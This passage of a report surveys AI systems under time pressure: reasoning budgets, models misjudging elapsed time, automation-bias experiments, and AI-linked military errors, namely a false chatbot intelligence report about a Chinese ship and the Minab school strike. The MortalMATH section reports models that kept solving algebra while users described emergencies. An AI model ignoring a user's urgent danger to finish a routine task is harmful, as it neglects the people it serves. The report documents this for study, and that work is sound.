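The researchers also sorted the failures by whether the model did not act in time or made a bad move. These are the results on the unfamiliar Frogger task at 50 tokens per step.

| How the model was trained | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by a bad move | Won |
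|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Game keeps moving, time shrinks gradually | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

With the fixed cap, the model made bad moves instead of late ones. At 400 tokens per step, however, the capped model won 97.2 percent of games, slightly more than the model with real-time training, so a simple cap may be enough when the deadline is loose.

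It is unclear how far these results apply outside games. Schneider and colleagues tested one small model on flat boards with a handful of possible moves, and their method requires control over how fast events happen, which a hospital doesn't have. Both studies mostly count time in tokens, which makes them easy to repeat but leaves out the queues and slower servers seen in the load test.

### Models that misjudge the time

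A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer how long it has been working unless its input shows the time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of AI agents negotiated a job offer within four to six minutes. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4 percent of deals when the agents learned the time limit only at the start, and 32 percent when each message also showed the seconds left. The model was able to negotiate, since it closed at least 98 percent of deals when the limit was on the number of turns instead of the time.

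Repeated reminders that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency worked better for this model than a countdown of the seconds left. Telling agents to keep track of the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 1.7 to 35.7 percent in a later round but slightly reduced GPT-5-mini's results. The countdown made a statistically clear difference in only five of ten model configurations. A team adding a clock to an operational system therefore has to test it with its own model.

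Newer agents can check a clock, and some use it well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three such agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents also had to forecast how long a task would take. On a smaller set, they estimated afterwards how long the task had taken, with timestamps and other clues removed. A factor of 2 in the table means that the typical time was twice or half what it should have been.

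| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Typical error in forecasting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical error afterwards, without time clues | 2.6× | 5.4× | 2.6× |

Fable had 75 seconds for one hard question, but it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, started counting from there and answered after 15 minutes. Even Astra overran by more than 5 percent on three-quarters of the shortest requests, though usually by a small amount. The agents were told to work for the full period, not to finish before it ended, so these figures don't measure missed deadlines. But they show that asking an agent to keep to a time is a weak safeguard when an answer that is a few seconds late is useless. The agents' time estimates afterwards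 were much better when the timestamps remained in the record, which is a reason to keep the timestamps.

A model can also fail to detect that a situation is urgent. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 150 scenarios, ranging from a noisy airport to stroke symptoms and a failed parachute. In each, the user describes the situation, then writes "Anyway" and asks for help with an algebra problem. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-nano still completed the algebra more than 95 percent of the time, and reasoning models took up to 15 seconds to respond. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, refused to do the algebra in nearly 80 percent of the most urgent cases. An instruction to put the user's safety first barely changed how the strongest reasoning models responded.

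Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers teaches models to finish the problem whatever else is happening. Their experiment can't establish this, and GPT-4.1-nano, which does not reason before answering, ignored the emergencies too. The test is also crude, because it counts any response without a mathematical answer in the standard format as a refusal. A model that tells the user to call an ambulance and then solves the equation therefore counts as having complied. The scenarios use only ten algebra problems, and the word "Anyway" encourages the model to move on. The result is best read as a reason to test whether a system drops a routine task when an emergency appears in the same message.

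### Choosing a fallback action and a reasoning budget

The threshold rule for acting on an uncertain warning also determines the fallback, with p estimated from the evidence people have before the model answers. In the 56-request load test, the fallback would have replaced 98.6 percent of thinking answers, so under that much load the choice of fallback matters more than the choice of model.

A reversible fallback is better still, because it preserves some of the value of a late answer. A dispatcher can send an ambulance at once and turn it back if the model later shows that the call was harmless, but a crew can't recall a missile. In the laboratory experiments, a late answer was worthless because rejecting a sample was final.

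Doing nothing is also a fallback, but it isn't always safe. Both the snake and a car may hit a wall if they keep going straight while the planner reasons. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored their recorded answers as though the laboratory accepted the sample whenever the model was late. Late answers then did far more harm, and at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds the usual calculation understated the advantage of thinking instead of overstating it. An evaluation done with one fallback therefore doesn't apply to a system with a different one. People must be able to carry out any fallback when the network is down.

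A fast answer can serve as a backup when a thinking answer is late. The software requests both at the same time and uses the thinking answer if it arrives in time, otherwise the fast one, and the preset action only if both fail. In a replay of recorded answers, this rule beat the better single mode by only 0.0077 points per decision, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

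A planner can set a reasoning budget by working backwards from the deadline. If a nurse must act within 45 seconds of a test result and needs 15 seconds to read the answer and respond, the machine has 30 seconds. At the speeds from the load test, the formula gives a limit of about 1,000 tokens on a quiet day and 350 in a crisis. If the answer needs 50 tokens, that leaves about 950 or 300 for reasoning. These are upper limits, because they are based on average speeds and some answers will be slower. At high load, the formula predicted that 11 percent of thinking answers would be on time, but only 1.4 percent were. A cautious planner would measure the slowest responses at peak load, set the cap well below the formula's result and have the software enforce it on the whole output, so that any reasoning that leaks into the answer also counts.

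If the cap is too small for useful reasoning, a model that answers well without reasoning is the better choice. Barazandeh and colleagues tested models on 480 laboratory decisions, a third of them deliberately hard. When only answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds counted, Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode did best, with a gain of 0.284, compared with 0.476 for perfect decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking gained only 0.047 by then, but 0.454 when late answers also counted. A faster, more expensive version of Opus led from 4 seconds, and the standard version had almost caught up by 10 seconds.

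Extra reasoning is not always worthwhile, even when there is time for it. Raising Haiku's effort from low to high brought no detectable improvement but slowed its answers: 99 percent arrived within 14.2 seconds, up from 8.6. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which an agent's longest deliberations took more time and tool calls without a matching gain in results.

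Starting earlier is another way to gain time, but it means working from less evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, points out that early work is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the burden of checking and redoing it when the facts change. A hospital could have a model begin with the ambulance crew's first report and update its advice when the blood results arrive. To avoid starting over, the software would need to record which conclusions depended on that first report.

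## Time pressure and the people who rely on the system

Even when an answer arrives on time, someone usually has to decide in the remaining seconds whether to act on it. A deadline can make that person more likely to follow bad advice or reject good advice.

Researchers distinguish several terms that overlap in ordinary speech. Trust is the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. A person relies on a system whenever its output changes what they do. A nurse who distrusts a triage score may still rely on it because she has no time to do anything else. Complacency means watching a system less closely than its record warrants. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people act on a wrong output despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice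 despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

### When following a system is a mistake

A person who follows a system that turns out to be wrong has relied on it too much only if the evidence available at the time favoured overruling it. A pilot who trusts an altimeter with an excellent record and no sign of a fault has decided well, even on the day it fails.

For a choice between two options, such as friend or enemy, arithmetic shows when that is so. Let a be the person's chance of being right without help on cases of this kind, b the system's chance, and c the chance that both are right. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

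P(system is right, given disagreement) = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c)

When a dispatcher and the software disagree on a yes-or-no question, the software is more likely to be right if it is more accurate overall, whether or not their errors are independent. If a hurried dispatcher is right 60 percent of the time, the software is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right 54 percent of the time and the software is right in about 86 percent of disagreements. When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the dispatcher should compare the probability that the software is right with the threshold for acting instead of with one half.

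Time pressure usually lowers an analyst's accuracy, while a classifier's stays the same. Relying more on the classifier under a deadline can therefore be sensible and doesn't prove bias. But the comparison has to use the classifier's accuracy in the conditions at hand, since a classifier that beats an analyst on clear days may do worse than the analyst in fog.

### The argument for a human reviewer

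Organisations often defend an imperfect system by pointing out that a person reviews its output before anyone acts. This assumes that the reviewer has time to examine the output, has information from another source, can tell good output from bad, and is free to reject it. If all of that is true, the reviewer will stop most of the system's errors.

The conclusion follows only if all four conditions hold for the same output. If each held in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in 41 percent. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, and that they sometimes aren't.

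### Too little time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured how time pressure affects people who use AI advice. In their main experiment, 316 American adults recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, using symptoms and logical rules shown on the screen. Half of the conditions included a timer that recommended 60 seconds per patient. The AI suggested the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a valid but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. One group saw the advice along with the puzzle. A second group had to answer first, then saw the advice and could revise. A third had no help, and a fourth, left out of the table, got a random mixture.

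| Help | Score without timer → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best suggestions that participants matched, so it counts some answers they would have reached alone.

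The timer made people who saw the advice first much more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. It also made the advice more valuable, since hurried participants scored 0.51 without help and the AI alone averaged 0.70. Following the AI more often was therefore largely reasonable, and its advice limited how much the time pressure lowered scores.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and those who had worked under the timer kept up much the same pace after it disappeared. A team that learns to approve recommendations quickly during a crisis might do the same on a quiet day.

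*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller shift in a pathology experiment with 28 participants. Their average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

The effect of time pressure on reliance may depend on which part of the decision is rushed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites research in which people relied on AI more when they had little time to study the problem beforehand, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. But in an experiment by Cao and colleagues, described by Swaroop and colleagues, less time before the first judgement did not consistently increase reliance, and less time to revise usually reduced it. People with no time to reconsider may keep the answer they already have.

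In the alien experiment, participants who were not under time pressure spent more than 75 seconds on a puzzle, with all the relevant facts on the screen. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation, and some of the facts they needed would not be on the screen.

### Nothing to check against

A reviewer with plenty of time still needs something to compare with the machine's output. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested people who had only a fading memory for comparison. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant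 could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile. There were 12 rounds, with no deadline for the decision and no feedback on who had been right.

In two experiments, a robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were in fact random and contradicted them half the time. In the laboratory version, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of disagreements. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 percent of the time. In the online version, with 423 people, participants reversed their identification in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Participants changed their decisions about firing at similar rates. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People changed their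 minds in 65.1 percent of disagreements even when a plain machine displayed its opinion as text.

Since b was 0.5 and a was well above it, participants would have done better to keep their first answers. But they couldn't know that the advice was random, and on average they were only about 55 percent confident in those answers, so deferring was more reasonable than the drop in accuracy makes it look. The clearer mistake was to assume the robot was competent when nothing in the experiment had shown it. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

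Someone reviewing a language model's report may have plenty of sources but too many claims to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90 percent of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. In its experiment, participants used a chatbot that was right half the time, and the researchers observed checking directly by recording which web pages participants visited.

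Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on hallucinated advice and found that nearly all recorded whether people relied on the advice, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it. A person who accepts a false answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked and missed the error. A warning might help in the first case, more time in the second, and better sources in the third.

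### Telling good output from bad

Professional knowledge protects people from AI errors less than one might hope. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

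Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. The recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Physicians had 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste can't explain the lower scores. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

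Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the rate fell to 19.8 percent for the least experienced and 45.5 percent for the most experienced.

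A record of accuracy can make a system's errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still be safer overall. If a system errs in 10 percent of cases and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, 4 percent of cases go wrong. If it errs in 1 percent and a complacent reviewer catches only 20 percent of the errors, 0.8 percent go wrong. In the second case, though, nearly all the safety comes from the system's accuracy, and the organisation can't count on the reviewer to catch most of the errors that remain.

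How software presents its advice can help people judge it. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling users where a system tends to fail looked more promising than a general warning, although the evidence is limited.

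Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The result suggests that a warning about a particular answer can help, but the traffic light may show green for a wrong answer if the three models share the first model's mistake.

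### Freedom to refuse and the Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its identification friend or foe system, which distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In its account, an error in an automated decision aid started a cascade of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it.

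These were poor conditions for human review. A crew that believes a missile is approaching has to decide before it arrives. One of the crew's main ways to recognise a friend had also failed, so the crew had less evidence to check the computer's classification against. And where the automated setting is the normal one, refusing it means departing from what the organisation expects, so a person who is formally free to refuse may have little practical freedom to do so.

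The presence of human crews did not prevent the deaths, but it is harder to say whether the crews showed automation bias. If their screens indicated a missile and no other available evidence contradicted this, the evidence may have favoured firing. The fault would then lie with the equipment and with the commanders who had made its settings the default. If the crews ignored available evidence to the contrary, they did show automation bias.

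Kahn and colleagues also argue that if personnel are ordered to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the failure lies with the command rather than with an operator's psychology. They apply this to Lavender, software that Israel has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to review each target. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, more time per target would not have been enough, because operators were applying a standard that their commanders had set.

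### Rejecting good advice

In 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Training crews simply to distrust their computers would make this kind of error more likely.

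Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 generalists and emergency physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected correct answers, and others may have asked the model the wrong questions.

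People can be especially wary when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, even when they agreed with its recommendation. Their statements about trust don't show how they would act with seconds to decide.

Other experiments found a benefit from assistance that was sometimes misleading. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. The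 cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors had no reference materials, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The experiment also shows how easily researchers can overstate automation bias if they have no comparison group. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8 percent of the time. Most of the first group's matching errors would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

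### From volunteers to trained operators

In the largest experiment on military decisions, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each image, then received a suggestion attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

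They switched after 23 percent of suggestions. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts a person about half the time, so they switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements. The chance of switching after AI advice also depended on people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people most prone to automation bias.

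However, the experiment measured how often participants switched from their own answer, not how often they were wrong. They got only 53 percent of the unhurried practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they often had no good reason to prefer their own answer. Switching was more common in harder rounds, but those rounds had both different time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time.

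Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for performance during practice, when the cadets did much better, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared.

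Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. That would be a good habit in real work, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and interpret this as a sign that training reduced automation bias but not algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates aversion because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The trial totals, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, match the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

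The cadets were the participants most like trained military operators, but they were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. An air-defence crew knows its equipment better and may have seen it fail. It also has to cope with fatigue, fear and orders. The medical trials tested working professionals, but on written or simulated cases, often with an unusually high rate of planted errors. The evidence from radiologists and physicians makes it likely that trained operators are also susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't establish how often they would follow it in live work. These experiments also tell us little about errors of omission, because participants nearly always received a suggestion and seldom had to notice that one was missing.

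### Making people commit first

Designers can reduce overreliance through cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. The software may require users to give their own answer first, impose a pause, or show its advice only on request. Swaroop and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues found such measures reduced overreliance, and that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

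Forcing takes extra time, which is easier to see under a deadline. Under the timer in the alien experiment, people who had to answer first matched 44 percent of the AI's flawed suggestions, compared with 59 percent for those who saw the advice first. But they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At those speeds, one person would handle about 65 cases an hour instead of 88. If 80 cases arrived each hour, the person who answered first would fall 15 further behind every hour, and patients in the queue would wait longer.

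The extra time did not clearly improve the results, since the scores of 0.76 and 0.74 were too close to tell apart. Requiring people to answer first can also make them neglect good advice. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after they have worked out their own conclusion.

Committing to an answer first also does little to help someone who has no firm basis for a judgement. Holbrook's participants all gave an answer before they heard from the robot, and they still reversed it in most disagreements. Those who kept their answers had been more confident in them. In the laboratory, their confidence was about 66 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who changed their answers.

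Forcing people to answer before they see the AI's advice may work better if designers reserve it for the people and cases that need it. Swaroop and colleagues found that a person's tendency to overrely was fairly stable, so overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted overreliance in the next ten. Among the half of participants who overrelied most, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent. The others did about as well when they saw the advice immediately, and finished sooner. The analysis was exploratory. The researchers also knew in advance which puzzles were hard, whereas a dispatch centre would have to estimate a call's difficulty during the call.

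## How a wrong claim becomes a reason to use force

An officer who orders a boarding or a missile strike seldom sees the output in which a claim first appeared. Analysts, software and staff officers have already passed the claim on, and each may have kept the conclusion but dropped the reasons to doubt it. Error propagation is the movement of a wrong claim along such a chain. At each handover, the claim gains authority and loses some of its provenance, the record of who or what produced it, when, from which evidence and with how much confidence.

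During the 2026 war with Iran, a wrong claim about a ship's cargo brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese vessel, and an outdated record of a building led them to fire missiles at a school.

### How a claim gains authority

Some of the uncertainty behind an AI system's answer is lost before anyone reads it. *The Dangers of Overreliance on Generative AI in the CT Fight* (Clark, 2025), a paper on counterterrorism (CT), gives the example of an algorithm that fills a gap in a sentence with "dog", the most likely word at about 85 percent. A user who sees only "dog" doesn't learn that "cat" and other words were also candidates.

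Claims also start to sound more certain as people shorten them. In an invented case, a chatbot writes that a crate "may hold" centrifuge parts, an analyst writes "probably holds" in a summary, and the order to the boarding party reads "holds". Nobody lied, but the boarding party cannot tell from the order that the original wording was "may hold".

A document's format makes its claims seem more authoritative. Officers learn over the years that a report in the standard layout comes from a trained analyst who has checked the sources, so they tend to trust the next one on sight. This habit was sensible when producing the layout took an analyst's time and training. A language model can produce the same layout in seconds from any content, so the layout is no longer evidence that anyone checked the sources.

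Repetition can do more damage than either. Let L be how many times likelier a report is to accuse a guilty ship than an innocent one. If a reader treats k documents as independent evidence, then

odds after reading = odds before × Lᵏ

Suppose 1 in 100 suspicious ships carries weapons parts and L is 20. One report raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 percent. If three offices each write up the same report and an officer counts their documents separately, the odds become 8,000:99, or about 99 percent. That would pass even the 98 percent threshold for firing on a vehicle that may carry a family, although nobody has learned anything new. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. The correct value of k is 1, but a reader can work that out only if the documents show where the claim came from.

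### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN broke the story of an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The public account of the episode comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNN. CNN sought comment from the Pentagon and from US Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii, but neither replied.

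The Hawaii command had gathered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases. It then produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo, according to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

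Forces then prepared to intercept the ship. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, cites four people for the overall account and two of them for the detail that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Ynetnews attributes the preparations to all four. In both retellings, military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

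Nobody has publicly explained what prompted that closer look. If a standing rule required it, the military's safeguards worked, though very late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended on who was on duty. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unknown which checks took place before the report reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

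One source called the report "entirely false", which is consistent with the decision to call off the operation. The same source said that it "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding. China could also have responded with a diplomatic protest. A source told CNN that the episode was not an isolated case, but there is no public count of others.

The story changed as news outlets repeated it. CNN's sources spoke of components for a weapons programme, but TechRadar wrote "nuclear arms on board" in its headline. A reader who saw only the headline would think the false report had described finished weapons.

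### Whether the chatbot hallucinated

Many retellings call the error a hallucination, which Ynetnews describes as credible but false information from an AI system. Under a stricter definition, a claim is a hallucination only if neither the model's sources nor the world supports it. The error meets that definition only if nothing in the manifest or the intercepts pointed to nuclear components, which the public account doesn't establish.

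Several other errors would count as misidentifying the cargo. The chatbot might have drawn a faulty inference from an accurate manifest, for example by assuming that a listed vacuum pump, which has both industrial and nuclear uses, was meant for nuclear use. The system might have retrieved a correct report about another ship with a similar name. Or an intercepted speaker might have been wrong about the cargo, and the chatbot might have repeated the mistake.

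Each possibility needs a different check. Tracing every statement to a line in a source would expose a pure invention, and comparing the ship's registration number would expose a mix-up between vessels. A specialist in nuclear technology would need to review an inference about industrial equipment. Exposing a false intercept would require a second, independent source, because the chatbot's answer would match the evidence it received.

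CNN also could not determine whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The distinction matters for tracing the error, although a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* thinks the difference is small. The official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A government system that searched secret databases itself might have kept a log of the documents it retrieved. If the analyst pasted extracts into a chat window, the choice of extracts could have caused the mistake.

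CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so even the claim that the report was false depends on the sources' description of what officials found. The officials halted an operation already under way, which suggests that they found strong evidence, but an outsider can't compare this case with measured hallucination rates or use it to judge any particular model.

### The school in Minab

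The public evidence about Minab, a town in southern Iran, is much more complete. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there. American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9:45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

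Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 180. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, gives the lower figure, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Fox News also quoted a journalist who objected in March that only the Iranian government had supplied numbers, and the US government had not confirmed any.

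Bloomberg interviewed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who asked not to be named. They described most of the steps inside the American military, and physical evidence supports the rest.

| What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval base | Documented in commercial satellite images |
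| A US analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| The site went into Maven, still classed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and became a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school | Documented by fragments; unnamed officials say two missiles |
| Someone approved the target | Who did so, and what evidence they saw, is not public |

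The old classification was once correct, because the school stands on land that used to be inside the military compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which dates the wall between the two to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. The school had a website and was active on social media. Anyone who looked at recent pictures or searched for the building online had a good chance of discovering that it was a school.

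At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the error at Minab. In 2019, almost seven years before the strike, the analyst had found the evidence needed to correct the record and logged remarks about the site. But the remarks were in one system and the classification was in another, so each new user of the targeting database received the claim without the objection to it. The failure to pass on the correction mattered as much as the spread of the error.

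The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Traditionally it has involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven, the Pentagon's fusion platform, now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. If a record wrongly identifies a school as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, a lawyer can correctly judge that such a facility is a lawful target and still approve an attack on the school. Having several reviewers adds little protection against this error if they all start from the same record.

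Military Times reported that Claude, the language model inside Maven, also drafted a legal justification for each strike. If it drafted one for Minab, the justification would have turned an old database entry into an argument for attack without indicating the entry's age. It is not publicly known whether Claude did so, or whether software or a person moved the site onto the list of recommended targets.

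Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators could not say why. If the software had no such function, a user who believed it did would have mistakenly taken the lack of a warning about the site as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

### The pace of the first day

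The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That demand shortened the time for finalising targets, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen at least some of the targets, including the school, beforehand, so the rate of attack does not show how long anyone spent on Minab.

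Preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The work included judging how each target served the aims of the operation, which isn't the same as confirming what a building is. A person who spends an hour with a file may still happen to notice a playground in a photograph, and faster software removes that chance unless someone adds a deliberate check.

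Scale creates a risk even when nobody hurries. If a fraction e of records is wrong in a way that would put civilians at the point of impact, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error among n targets is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 records in a target database is wrong, a campaign against 1,000 targets drawn from it has a 63 percent chance of including at least one wrong record. A campaign against ten targets has a 1 percent chance. A history of few mistakes in small operations therefore gives little assurance about a very large one.

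Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest ways to strike that endanger them less. Their staff fell by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site.

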